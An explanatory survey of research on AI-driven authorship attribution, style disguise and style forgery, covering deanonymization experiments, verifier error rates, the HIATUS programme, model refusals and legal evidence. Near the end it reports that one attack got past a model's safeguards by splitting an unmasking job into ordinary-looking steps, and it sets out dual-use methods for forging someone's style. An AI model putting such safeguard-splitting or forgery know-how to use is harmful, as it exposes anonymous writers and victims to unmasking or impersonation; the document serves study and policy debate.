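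A language model with web access can find a person's name directly from an anonymous profile. Lermen and colleagues gave such a model descriptions of 338 Hacker News users without their names or links. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. They also tried it on published interviews with scientists, from which the publisher had removed some identifying details. It appeared to identify nine of 33 people, although the researchers could not confirm every match.

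These success rates would probably be lower for careful people. Most of the tests used accounts whose owners had publicly revealed who they were, or two halves of one person's activity on the same site. Someone who wants to stay anonymous may share fewer facts and behave differently on each account.

### What a rewrite can remove

Rewriting a text can remove its author's characteristic spelling, punctuation, vocabulary and sentence structure, which protects some writers from being identified. It more than halved frontier models' accuracy at identifying who wrote private reviews. It should help most when the text reveals little about its writer and the investigator has neither a suspect nor a copy of the rewriting software. The protection weakens when the investigator trains a model on similar rewrites, and almost disappears when the software makes predictable changes.

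Having a chatbot write the whole text seems to hide the author more. Fable 5.2 named the reviewers behind 45.4% of the public reviews that Pangram labelled human, 23.8% of those it labelled mixed and 3.5% of those it labelled AI-generated. But the models may have less information about people who rely heavily on chatbots, so the AI's prose may not account for the whole difference. A chatbot that writes a whole review may also supply many of its opinions, leaving less of the reviewer's own thinking to recognise.

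Wang's survey assumes that people who want to disguise their style have already removed personal details from the text. Removing those details is harder than deleting names. Wang cites an estimate that gender, date of birth and postcode were together enough to single out 63% of people in the United States in 2000. Less obvious facts, such as an unusual career or a familiar argument, can also narrow the list of possible authors. If a whistleblower's report describes a meeting of four people, the author can still be traced to that group after software has rewritten every sentence. The whistleblower would have to leave out the meeting to hide better, but it may be the report's most important evidence.

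## Can a person's style be forged?

Forgers can copy a person's writing well enough to fool people who know that person, at least for a while, and some murderers have done it by hand. The murderers of Danielle Jones in 2001 and Jenny Nicholl in 2005 texted the victims' families from the victims' phones to mislead the investigations. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) recounts these cases and two others. In 2009 Christopher Birks murdered his wife Amanda and used her phone to text himself and some of her friends. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie on a trip around the world, then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years.

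The emails Starbuck forged in his wife Debbie's name fooled some of the people who received them, but not the linguists who later analysed them. Starbuck had noticed that Debbie often used semicolons, so he put semicolons in the forged emails. The linguists could tell that the two of them used semicolons for different grammatical purposes. For example, one writer might put a semicolon between two complete sentences, while another might put it before an afterthought.

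Fooling a reader is easier than fooling a verification system. A mother who gets a text from her daughter's number assumes her daughter wrote it and has little reason to study the punctuation. A verification system ignores the number and compares measurable features of the message's style with the person's known writing. Gupta and Ishihara cite studies in which readers failed to notice that a language model had imitated a particular person, and they warn that even a poor imitation may deceive someone who isn't looking closely. The main experiments of 2025 and 2026 tested only software, so a forgery that failed in them might still have fooled a relative or colleague.

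### Imitations that verifiers rejected

Zeng and Nini tested whether a forger with no technical skill could get past a verification system. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, samples of a person's writing and a text by someone else, and asked it to rewrite that text as if the person had written it. The samples were Enron emails, text messages and tweets. Within each genre, GPT-4o rewrote the same source text for every person it imitated, so the content stayed constant. The four prompts ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and versions and chose the best by voting.

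Six verifiers then compared each imitation with the target's genuine writing. Three were neural, including LUAR and STAR, and three used word or character statistics. One of the statistical verifiers, LambdaG, builds a model of each person's grammar from function words and calculates how much more probable the questioned text is under that model than under models of other people. For all three statistical verifiers, Zeng and Nini replaced most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels for their word class, so that the verifiers could not rely on subject matter.

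Each verifier produced a likelihood ratio, the same kind of evidence that Mosteller and Wallace calculated from "upon". The great majority of the ratios favoured a different author. The rejections were strongest for tweets and weakest for emails. Only one neural verifier, AdHominem, often gave inconclusive results. No prompt was consistently better than the others, and the elaborate ones had no clear advantage over the single-sentence prompt.

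LUAR and STAR rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected ordinary texts by other people. On emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69% higher for the imitations. Since a rate cannot exceed 100%, LUAR must have wrongly matched at least 41% of the ordinary emails by colleagues to the author.

Zeng and Nini suggest that the imitations used too many different words. One of their measures is the type–token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "I think it is fine and I think it will work" has eight different words out of eleven, a ratio of 0.73. People repeat their favourite words and phrases, but GPT-4o's imitations were less repetitive in all three genres, so a verifier that relies on an author's recurring phrases finds fewer of them. LUAR and STAR may also be reacting to machine-like prose in general, in which case their success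 is weak evidence that they would catch a skilled human forger.

### A verifier that was easier to fool

*Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin, Leekha and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher success rates, up to 78% for impersonation and 92% for obfuscation. Its verifier, BigBird, scores each pair of texts and attributes them to one author if the score is at least 0.29. Alperin and colleagues chose this threshold because it made missed matches and false matches equally common.

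The impersonation experiment used the five most prolific authors in a collection of fan fiction as targets, with four to eight sample stories each. Excerpts from each target's stories were paired with excerpts by other writers, giving about 500 pairs per target. A small open model, Mistral, then rewrote the other writer's excerpt in the target's style. An attack succeeded if BigBird correctly judged that the original excerpts were by different authors but judged that the rewritten pair was by the same author.

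The 78% was for the easiest target under favourable conditions. Mistral averaged 50%, and a larger model averaged 55%. When Mistral used all of each target's sample stories, its success rate ranged from 35% for one author to 75% for another. The 92% was for disguising celebrities' tweets, which is easier than forging a style because almost any large change to a text can lower BigBird's score.

The experiment favoured the forger because the excerpts were only about 250 tokens long, which gave BigBird little evidence. The main results also lack a control in which Mistral imitates someone other than the target, so some rewrites may have crossed the threshold without resembling the target in particular. Rewriting sometimes changed the story. In one original passage, Chix's wings knock a man down, but in the rewrite by STRAP, which Alperin and colleagues also tested, Chix falls instead.

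### The same emails, with the opposite result

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested six models on news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs by 400 ordinary people. For each test, a model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and wrote its own version from the summary. A verifier then judged whether the imitation and the real text had the same author, and a separate attributor ranked all 50 to 150 authors in that genre. As a control, Wang and colleagues repeated the test with four of the models, giving them only the summary.

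The table shows the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The "top five" columns give the percentage of texts for which the attributor ranked the target among the five most likely authors.

| Genre | Verifier matched, five samples | Verifier matched, no samples | Top five, five samples | Top five, no samples | Top five, person's real texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 97.4 | 93.9 | 92.2 | 87.7 | 94.9 |
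| Emails | 96.4 | 86.0 | 59.6 | 28.9 | 79.8 |
| Forum posts | 65.9 | 53.3 | 35.6 | 19.1 | 89.7 |
| Blogs | 21.3 | 10.4 | 44.3 | 19.6 | 95.5 |

The 97.4% for news is weak evidence that Gemini forged the journalists' style, because the verifier also matched 93.9% of the articles that Gemini wrote without seeing any of the journalist's work. Those articles covered the same events as the real ones, and journalists tend to have their own subjects, so content alone was enough for a match. The writing samples made a clearer difference in the other genres, but on blogs the verifier still rejected almost four in five imitations.

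Wang and colleagues' email test can be compared directly with Zeng and Nini's, because both used GPT-4o and the Enron collection. Wang and colleagues' verifier matched 96% of GPT-4o's imitations to the target, while Zeng and Nini's verifiers mostly rejected theirs. The main difference is probably that Zeng and Nini's imitations kept the content of a stranger's email, whereas Wang and colleagues' had the same subject matter as the real emails. Their verifier matched 85% of GPT-4o's emails even when the model had no samples of the target's writing. Wang and colleagues had also trained their verifiers on writing by the same 150 people, whereas Zeng and Nini used established methods, most of them designed or adjusted to ignore topic.

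A forger who knows what the target would write about has an advantage against a verifier that relies on content, regardless of how well they imitate the target's style. Such a verifier would be a poor defence against a jealous spouse or a colleague, who knows the target's plans, friends and projects.

Wang and colleagues also ran the imitations through GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text. It classified at least 99% of people's real texts as human, but only 54% of Gemini's imitated emails and about a fifth of its imitations in the other genres. For GPT-4o, the figure was below 1% in every genre except email. A forgery that passed the verifier would therefore often still have looked machine-written.

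### Copying instead of imitating

In November 2026 Gupta and Ishihara published a test of newer models in which similar content could not help. From the Amazon reviewers in their comparison of style networks, they chose the 100 most consistent, judged by how similar the style vectors of each reviewer's own reviews were. Each model received three reviews by one person and wrote a new one about a different kind of product. They used a short prompt and a more detailed one that described what to imitate and told the model not to copy sentences or phrases.

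An imitation counted as successful if its LUAR-MUD vector was within 0.265 of the person's samples, the threshold Gupta and Ishihara set on real reviews. The table also shows how many sentences each model copied exactly from the samples.

| Model | Success, short prompt | Success, detailed prompt | Copied sentences, short prompt | Copied sentences, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% | 743 | 690 |
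| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% | 38 | 2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% | 34 | 47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 0% | 13 | 1 |

The imitations by each of the five models other than Gemini 3 Pro averaged a distance of at least 0.377 from the samples, slightly more than the 0.371 between two reviews by different people. At this threshold, roughly 7% of pairs by different people would match by accident, so a random stranger's review would probably have passed more often than these imitations. Similarly, Zeng and Nini found that verifiers rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than genuine texts by other people.

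Gemini 3 Pro did better largely because it reused wording from the samples. Gupta and Ishihara compared sentences by their trigrams, which are runs of three words. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". The two sentences share five of their ten distinct trigrams, so their overlap is 0.5. On average, the closest match between Gemini's text and a person's samples scored above 0.9. When Gupta and Ishihara split each person's six real reviews into two groups of three, the closest match between the groups averaged 0.33.

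People reuse their own sentences. Gupta and Ishihara found 58 exact repeats between the two halves of the 100 reviewers' own work. Except for Gemini, the models mostly repeated the person's phrases less than the person did, which may be one reason their imitations failed. A match made by copying is as useful to a forger as one made by learning the style, unless an investigator has the same samples and can find the copied sentences. If the forger copied from private emails that the investigator has never seen, the sentences would look like the victim's own phrasing.

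Five of the six models imitated a person more closely when that person's writing samples were more alike. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.66 for Gemini and 0.51 for Claude. Part of this effect may be geometric, because any text is on average farther from scattered samples than from tightly grouped ones. Unusual styles were not reliably easier or harder to imitate. The experiment used only very consistent writers, so the success rates would probably be lower for typical reviewers.

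### Imitating someone from memory

All these forgers worked from samples of the target's writing. After finding that frontier models could name many writers from a single text, Desai and colleagues tested whether a model could imitate a writer without samples. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a username and the name of a Reddit forum, and asked for two comments in that person's style. Opus then tried to name the author of each forged comment, as it had done for real ones. The table divides the 565 accounts by whether Opus had rated the username as familiar and whether it had identified the person from real comments.

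| Opus 5.5 and the account | Accounts | Named the target from at least one imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, and identified from real comments | 166 | 74 (45%) |
| Familiar, but not identified | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| Not familiar, but identified | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| Neither | 149 | 0 |

Naming one user without a list of candidates is much harder than deciding whether two texts match, so 45% is a high success rate for a forger with no writing samples. It suggests that the model had learned enough about these people in training to imitate them recognisably. Across all 565 accounts, the success rate was about 16%.

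However, Opus was judging its own imitations. It may have written a caricature of the user and then recognised it, while another attributor or the user's friends might see no resemblance. The comments may also have contained the user's favourite subjects and opinions, which would help identify the target even if the style was wrong. Testing with a different model as the judge, or with people who know the user, would show how much of the 45% a forger could rely on.

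### Which differences matter most

The prompt seems to explain little of the disagreement. Zeng and Nini's four prompts gave similar results, and Gupta and Ishihara's detailed prompt changed the average distance by less than 0.02 for every model except Grok, which did worse with it. More samples did not help much. Wang and colleagues found that the verifier's and attributor's results changed little between two samples and ten. Alperin and colleagues had an average success rate of 46% with one story, 61% with three and 51% with all of them. The choice of samples can matter, though. When Wang and colleagues gave the models only samples on the same topic as the text they had to write, the target was in the top five for 36% of emails, down from 69%, perhaps because the samples showed less of the person's range.

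The measured success rate of a forgery depends heavily on the verifier and its threshold. Gemini 3 Pro's reviews were at an average distance of 0.300 from the samples, so a threshold of 0.30 instead of 0.265 would have counted roughly half of them as successes. If the distances between real reviews follow bell curves, the same change would raise false matches between different people from about 7% to about 16%. A success rate therefore means little without the verifier's false match rate. Alperin and colleagues set their threshold to balance BigBird's errors, but did not use the error rate in their results.

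The target's published writing matters most when the forger has no samples. Opus 5.5 did well only with users whose writing it already recognised, and most private people have not published enough for that. To imitate them, a forger needs samples and a model that can use them, and models released up to January 2026 used samples badly unless they copied from them. Of the five experiments, only Desai and colleagues' included a later model, so the low rates for GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 may not apply to the models of late 2026.

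A determined forger could do more than write a prompt. Systems trained on a person's writing can imitate it more closely, and a forger can use a verifier to test and improve the imitation. Some evidence for this comes from a related problem. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to make one AI's summaries pass for another's. It fooled classifiers it had never queried 61% of the time. Private individuals would be harder targets because, unlike AI models, they don't produce unlimited text to learn from.

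Repeated attempts would also help a forger. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 2.5% of Gupta and Ishihara's tests. If each attempt had an independent 2.5% chance, a forger who made 100 attempts and checked each against the verifier would have about a 92% chance of at least one success. Attempts on one person are not independent, because some people are much harder to imitate, but the success rate for single attempts still understates what a patient forger could do. The forger would still need to guess which verifier the investigator will use.

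### What a match means for an innocent person

A verifier's match is strong evidence that a person wrote a text only if a text by someone else would be unlikely to match. Forgery weakens this evidence because the forger is trying to produce a match. Gupta and Ishihara chose their 100 reviewers so that any two reviews by the same person fall within the threshold for a match, which means a genuine text would always match. A text by an unrelated person would match about 7% of the time, and a forgery by Gemini 3 Pro 32.5% of the time.

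Suppose one of these reviewers denies writing a threatening message that matches her style. The match multiplies the odds that she wrote it, rather than an unrelated stranger, by 1/0.07, or about 14. It multiplies the odds that she wrote it, rather than someone forging her style with Gemini, by only 1/0.325, or about 3. An investigator who initially thought she and a forger were equally likely to have written it should now think there is about a 75% chance that she did. Accusing her would therefore carry about a one-in-four chance of accusing the victim of a forgery. This calculation assumes that match rates are the same for threatening messages as for product reviews, which nobody has tested.

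The people whose style is easiest to forge are also those for whom a match looks strongest. Someone who writes very consistently is easier for a verifier to match and, in Gupta and Ishihara's tests, was also easier to imitate. A well-known writer's work is public, so a forger has samples to copy. In either case, a confident match could be a forgery by anyone with a motive to attribute words to that person.

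An investigator can look for signs of forgery, but each can have an innocent explanation. A large number of copied sentences is suspicious. Gemini copied about four for each new review, while the reviewers repeated fewer than one on average between their two sets of three reviews. People do sometimes repeat themselves, so one or two repeated sentences don't prove forgery. Prose that reads like AI may be forged, or the person may have asked a chatbot to polish a draft. Records of which device or account sent a message don't depend on style, but a forger may have the victim's phone, as Jenny Nicholl's killer did.

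The possibility of forgery also helps guilty people, because the real author of a threat can claim that someone imitated them. A verifier's score cannot settle that claim, since it measures only how similar the texts are. The investigator would need evidence about who had samples of the accused person's writing, the opportunity to forge the message and a reason to do so.

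## Who gains from these tools, and what limits on them are proposed?

Forgers can use a network that detects forged emails to train another network to write them, and whistleblowers can use it to check whether they have disguised their writing style. Researchers often build tools for hiding, forging and identifying authorship from parts of one another, so it is hard to restrict the harmful uses without also restricting the protective ones.

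### One style vector, three uses

LUAR began as an attributor. AuthorMix later used STAR, a similar network, to reward rewrites that came closer to a chosen novelist's style. Bao and Carpuat (2024), in *Keep It Private*, used LUAR to reward the opposite. Their system, KiP, trains a language model to rewrite Reddit comments and scores each attempt:

reward = 3 ln(style distance) + 2 ln(meaning) + ln(fluency) + ln(grammar)

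The style distance is the cosine distance between the LUAR vectors of the original and the rewrite. The meaning score is the cosine similarity between two vectors that represent content. Other rules penalise repetition and large changes in length.

Suppose a new rewrite raises the style distance from 0.30 to 0.45 and lowers the meaning score from 0.90 to 0.75. The style term rises by 3 ln(0.45/0.30), or 1.22, and the meaning term falls by 2 ln(0.90/0.75), or 0.36, so training favours the new rewrite even though it has lost some meaning. If a programmer replaced distance from the original with closeness to another person's texts, the same formula would train a model to forge that person's style.

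Bao and Carpuat also tested KiP's rewrites by using LUAR to find 100 Reddit users among 68,000, from 16 comments by each. LUAR placed the right person in its top eight 93% of the time with the original comments, and 2% of the time with rewrites from KiP's most effective version. This test favours KiP, which was trained to evade LUAR, but a separate verifier that counts runs of characters also did worse. Its score for recognising texts by the same person fell from 71 to 42 out of 100.

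Very small changes can defeat a single attribution method. A program that only put the comments in lower case and tidied their spacing and punctuation cut LUAR's success rate from 93% to 30%, but the character-counting verifier did as well as before.

Investigators can use the rewriting software too. An attributor trained on Mutant-X rewrites recovered nearly all the accuracy that Mutant-X had taken away.

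### A contest between hiding and identifying

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set up a programme both to identify writers and to hide them. In its call for proposals, *Human Interpretable Attribution of Text using Underlying Structure (HIATUS) Program* (2022), IARPA asked for a style space in which an author's texts stay close together across genres and topics. Teams had to use this space to build two programs, one to attribute texts to their authors and one to rewrite texts so that attribution fails.

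Each team set its own two programs against each other during development. Independent evaluators then tested them against rival teams' programs, on documents the teams had not seen. Programme manager Timothy McKinnon said in IARPA's announcement, *HIATUS* (2022), that this competition would "quickly drive development on both sides". The programs also had to explain their answers to non-experts. This matters because someone wrongly accused of writing a text can dispute a stated reason more easily than a score.

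The evaluators had to build new test collections, since ordinary ones seldom contain one person's writing in several genres. They gathered documents online and paid people to write others that would blend in, so that they knew who wrote those. According to IARPA (2025), the data includes English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian. Published research now uses it too; for example, *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (2025) tests a system on HIATUS documents from five genres.

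IARPA planned to run the programme for 45 months, from late 2022 to mid-2026. GSA's *Experiments*, a US General Services Administration page, offers the attribution and privacy software free to federal agencies and their contractors, and several agencies already have some of it. A whistleblower inside one of those agencies could hardly request the privacy software without attracting attention.

HIATUS also funded public research. Bao and Carpuat published KiP's code, and *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution* (2025) examines whether attribution systems wrongly name some people as the author more often than others.

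### Giving language models all three roles

Nguyen, Hu and Le (2025), in *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy*, tested four language models on authorship obfuscation, imitation and verification. The texts were speeches by US presidents, posts by active users of the question-and-answer site Quora, and essays by members of the public.

OpenAI's o3-mini was best at verifying authorship, with an accuracy of 89%, compared with 39% for Gemini 2.0. It also scored best at obfuscation, while GPT-4o-mini scored best at imitation. The rewriting scores are hard to interpret because the measure barely distinguishes hiding from imitating. On a scale from 0 to 1 for similarity to the author's vocabulary, GPT-4o-mini's disguised texts scored 0.12 and o3-mini's imitations scored 0.11.

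Nguyen and colleagues tested how the roles affect one another by giving o3-mini only rewritten texts as samples of a person's writing, then asking it to judge whether a genuine text was by the same person. The table shows its accuracy when the rewriting model also had personal details, such as the author's name.

| Rewriting model | Disguised speeches | Disguised Quora posts | Disguised essays | Imitated speeches | Imitated Quora posts | Imitated essays |
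|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 67% | 59% | 73% | 78% | 68% |
| o3-mini | 58% | 59% | 51% | 70% | 73% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 66% | 69% | 61% | 87% | 89% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 57% | 51% | 65% | 82% | 67% |

When DeepSeek disguised the writing, the verifier's accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Gemini's imitations of speeches and Quora posts were about as useful to the verifier as genuine samples, so forgeries in a file of someone's known writing might go unnoticed. But the models were rewriting the authors' own texts, and the subject matter may have helped the verifier.

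Verification affects imitation and disguise by selecting the writing samples they use. When a verifier wrongly accepted other people's texts, the resulting imitations and disguises differed more from those based only on genuine samples. The effect was smallest with o3-mini, which made the fewest false matches. A forger who collects unsigned posts would therefore benefit from a better verifier.

Personal details helped the imitators and the verifier, and generally made disguise harder. The effect was largest for the presidents, probably because the models had already been trained on a lot of their writing.

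Nguyen and colleagues also ran five rounds in which one model imitated the author and another then disguised the result. Each imitation partly restored the author's style, but less so in later rounds. They conclude that obfuscation generally beats imitation.

Obfuscation is the easier task, though, and the texts also got worse. Generic, repetitive content replaced subjects such as war and jobs, and GPTZero classified most of the Quora posts and essays as machine-written after the second round. A whistleblower couldn't use a report that no longer covered its subject. The study had no human judges, and its models are far behind those of late 2026.

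### Who needs to hide, and who needs to know

Desai and colleagues mention reviewers who could face retaliation from authors whose papers they rejected, and whistleblowers, activists and survivors of abuse, whose safety may depend on anonymity. The people trying to identify them also have different resources. For example, a woman who uses a new account to ask for legal advice may need to hide from a former partner who already suspects her and has years of her messages. In Zhang and Zhang's tests, plain paraphrasing helped least against someone who already had a suspect and plenty of writing samples.

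Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could link the accounts of dissidents and journalists to their real names, and that companies could connect forum posts to customer records for advertising. Fraudsters could build detailed profiles of many people and write a scam tailored to each one. An extortionist could search for embarrassing accounts and demand money from their owners.

Crime victims may need attribution, for example to find out who sent them anonymous threats. Bao and Carpuat warn that good obfuscation lets people threaten and bully others without consequences. Attribution also served the victim when linguists analyzed the emails that Jamie Starbuck forged in his wife's name. IARPA and GSA list malicious information campaigns, human trafficking and online fraud among the problems that HIATUS could help investigate.

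Attribution can also expose sock puppets, which are accounts that one person runs while pretending to be several people. A moderator who suspects that one person posted enthusiastic reviews from twenty accounts needs to know only whether the accounts share an author. Checking this intrudes much less on privacy than naming the author. The evidence can still mislead, because people who polish their reviews with the same chatbot will write more alike.

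Attribution can also harm people who wrote nothing anonymously. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* reports that John Carreyrou argued in The New York Times in 2026 that the British computer scientist Adam Back was Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown creator of Bitcoin. Back denies it. Computerised stylometry had not given Carreyrou a satisfactory answer, so he examined vocabulary, hyphenation mistakes and British spellings himself. Bitcoin's creator is widely thought to own a fortune in it, so naming the wrong person could make them a target for extortion.

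### Has anonymous writing ended?

Some of the public debate in 2026 came from writers who tested chatbots on their own writing. According to Techdirt, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from an unpublished political column, and it named her as the author. It also named her from a school progress report, a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier and about 500 words of an unpublished fantasy novel. ChatGPT and Gemini mostly guessed other writers. Piper concluded, "Whatever goods anonymity ever offered us, we will have to do without them."

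Werdmüller reports a more mixed result in *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing*. Claude named him from a few paragraphs about open social networks, which he often writes about, but not from his short fiction. He thinks most people have published too little for a model to identify them, but that anyone who regularly publishes in the open should expect models to recognise their work.

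Testing whether a chatbot can identify one's own writing can give misleading results, because the software may have access to the user's account details. In an early run by Desai and colleagues, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, quoted the account holder's email address when it attributed a text by that person. Piper had turned off the chatbot's memory, and Werdmüller used an account that wasn't connected to him. Desai and colleagues ran nearly all their tests through an API, an interface for programs, so that the models didn't receive account details.

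Their results brought the debate to universities when Weinberg (2026) reported them on a news site for philosophers, in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*. Peer reviewers may soften their criticism if they expect the author to paste the review into a chatbot to find out who wrote it.

Time favors investigators, because they can keep an anonymous text and try each new model on it, while the writer has to evade every attribution model that anyone builds later. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 less than two months after Opus 5.5, and Fable 5.2 did better than Opus 5.5 on every collection of texts. Deleting old posts does not remove what existing models have learned from them, but it may help against future models and systems that collect posts afresh, unless someone has kept a copy.

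Investigators also have lower costs. Lermen and colleagues point out that their models use the same clues as a skilled human investigator and differ mainly in price. The lower price changes more for ordinary people, whom nobody would have paid to investigate, than for dissidents, who were already at risk because a government would pay a team to find them.

Investigators have much less of an advantage against people who have published little. Opus 5.5 could not name the writer of any of the 91 stories by unknown authors. Across all kinds of text, it named the writer of fewer than 2% of the texts by people it labelled as unfamiliar. But being little known doesn't protect someone from an employer with an archive of staff emails, who can compare an anonymous complaint with every employee's writing. Investigators therefore have the advantage against people who publish a lot under their own names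 and people whose writing they already have. Anyone else can still post anonymously with a good chance of staying unnamed, if the facts in the text don't give them away.

### Asking models to refuse

Fable 5.2 refuses some requests to name an author, and in Desai and colleagues' test it did so more often through Claude Code than through the API. It gave no answer on 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments (26%) through Claude Code and on 14 (1%) through the API. A harasser refused by one product can try the other.

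Privacy concerns explain only some of the refusals. Through the API, Fable declined in writing or described the author only as "anonymous" in 162 cases across all the texts, and mentioned privacy or the risk of naming the wrong person in 50 of them. Anthropic's own filter blocked answers about 20 public peer reviews, whose authors were already publicly known, but only 3 Reddit comments. The filter may have been reacting to the reviews' subject matter.

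Desai and colleagues suggest that developers make their models refuse these requests more often. Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals would stop a system like theirs, which divides the work into summarising, searching and ranking, because each step looks like an ordinary task. They cite an attack by Li that got past a model's safeguards by splitting the job in this way and identified six of 24 scientists from interview transcripts.

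More refusals would also make it harder for people to protect themselves. A whistleblower might ask a model to name the author of her own draft, to check whether its style identifies her. Her employer would make the same request after receiving the report, and a model cannot reliably tell the two apart. A rule that blocks both requests protects her only if the employer has no other model to use.

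### Limits on data, and tools that run at home

Lermen and colleagues propose that websites limit how quickly a program can download users' posts, detect automated collection and restrict bulk exports. AI companies could also monitor their services for customers trying to unmask people. Limits on downloads would slow a system that must collect thousands of accounts before it can match them, but would do little against a chatbot that has already learned the writer's style and needs only one text. They could still reduce what future models learn.

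Lermen and colleagues suggest that researchers check whether language models can identify the people in a dataset before releasing it, since they can't withdraw it afterwards. Organisations that publish collections of text could run the same test.

Nguyen and colleagues call for software that warns writers when a draft could identify them. If such a tool runs on a company's servers, the company receives the draft, often with the user's account and payment details. To limit this exposure when testing confidential peer reviews, Desai and colleagues sent only the text of each review and kept the reviewers' names on their own computers. They ran one model only on hosts that keep no data, and used the others under terms that exclude customers' text from training. Such terms may still allow a company to store the text for a time.

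Authors who run a rewriting program on their own computer don't have to send the original text to an outside service. JAMDEC uses a small model, and the largest model in KiP has 770 million parameters, few enough to run on a laptop. But Ma and colleagues found that both systems give only limited protection to people who post often.

Researchers also have to decide how much of their work to release. Lermen and colleagues kept their code and processed data private because releasing them would make it trivial to attack real accounts. Desai and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publication and withheld the models' guesses about authors, but they published their prompts. They argue that anyone can already paste a text into a chatbot, so delay would only keep writers from learning about the risk.

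### Style as legal evidence

Some existing law applies to these tools. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, covers information about anyone whom others could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. Whether they are likely to use a method depends partly on its cost, the time it takes and the available technology. When software can identify a writer for a few dollars, without days of detective work, more supposedly anonymous text should qualify for protection.

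US federal judges decide whether to admit expert evidence under a standard from the 1993 Supreme Court case Daubert v. Merrell Dow. They can consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed and accepted it, and how often it is wrong. The error rate is difficult to establish for stylistic evidence because it changes with the length and type of text and the number of suspects. Gupta and Ishihara's false match rate of about 7% applies to product reviews on one website, but a court would need a rate for texts like the one in dispute.

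Another problem with evidence from a frontier model is that the model may give a different name when asked again. When Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on the same Reddit comments, its accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%, but it gave the same name all five times for only 33% of the comments. Most of the changes were from one wrong name to another, so an expert could at least repeat the question and discard unstable answers.

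A match too weak to convict someone may still be enough earlier in an investigation. *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (Schneier, 2026), a post on Schneier's security blog, drew attention to Lermen and colleagues' work. One reader argued that the work could help identify teenagers who abuse others online. Another replied that a likely match cannot prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but might someday persuade a judge to issue a search warrant. A search could then confirm or refute the match with evidence that doesn't depend on style. If the match was wrong, the police would still have searched an innocent person's home.
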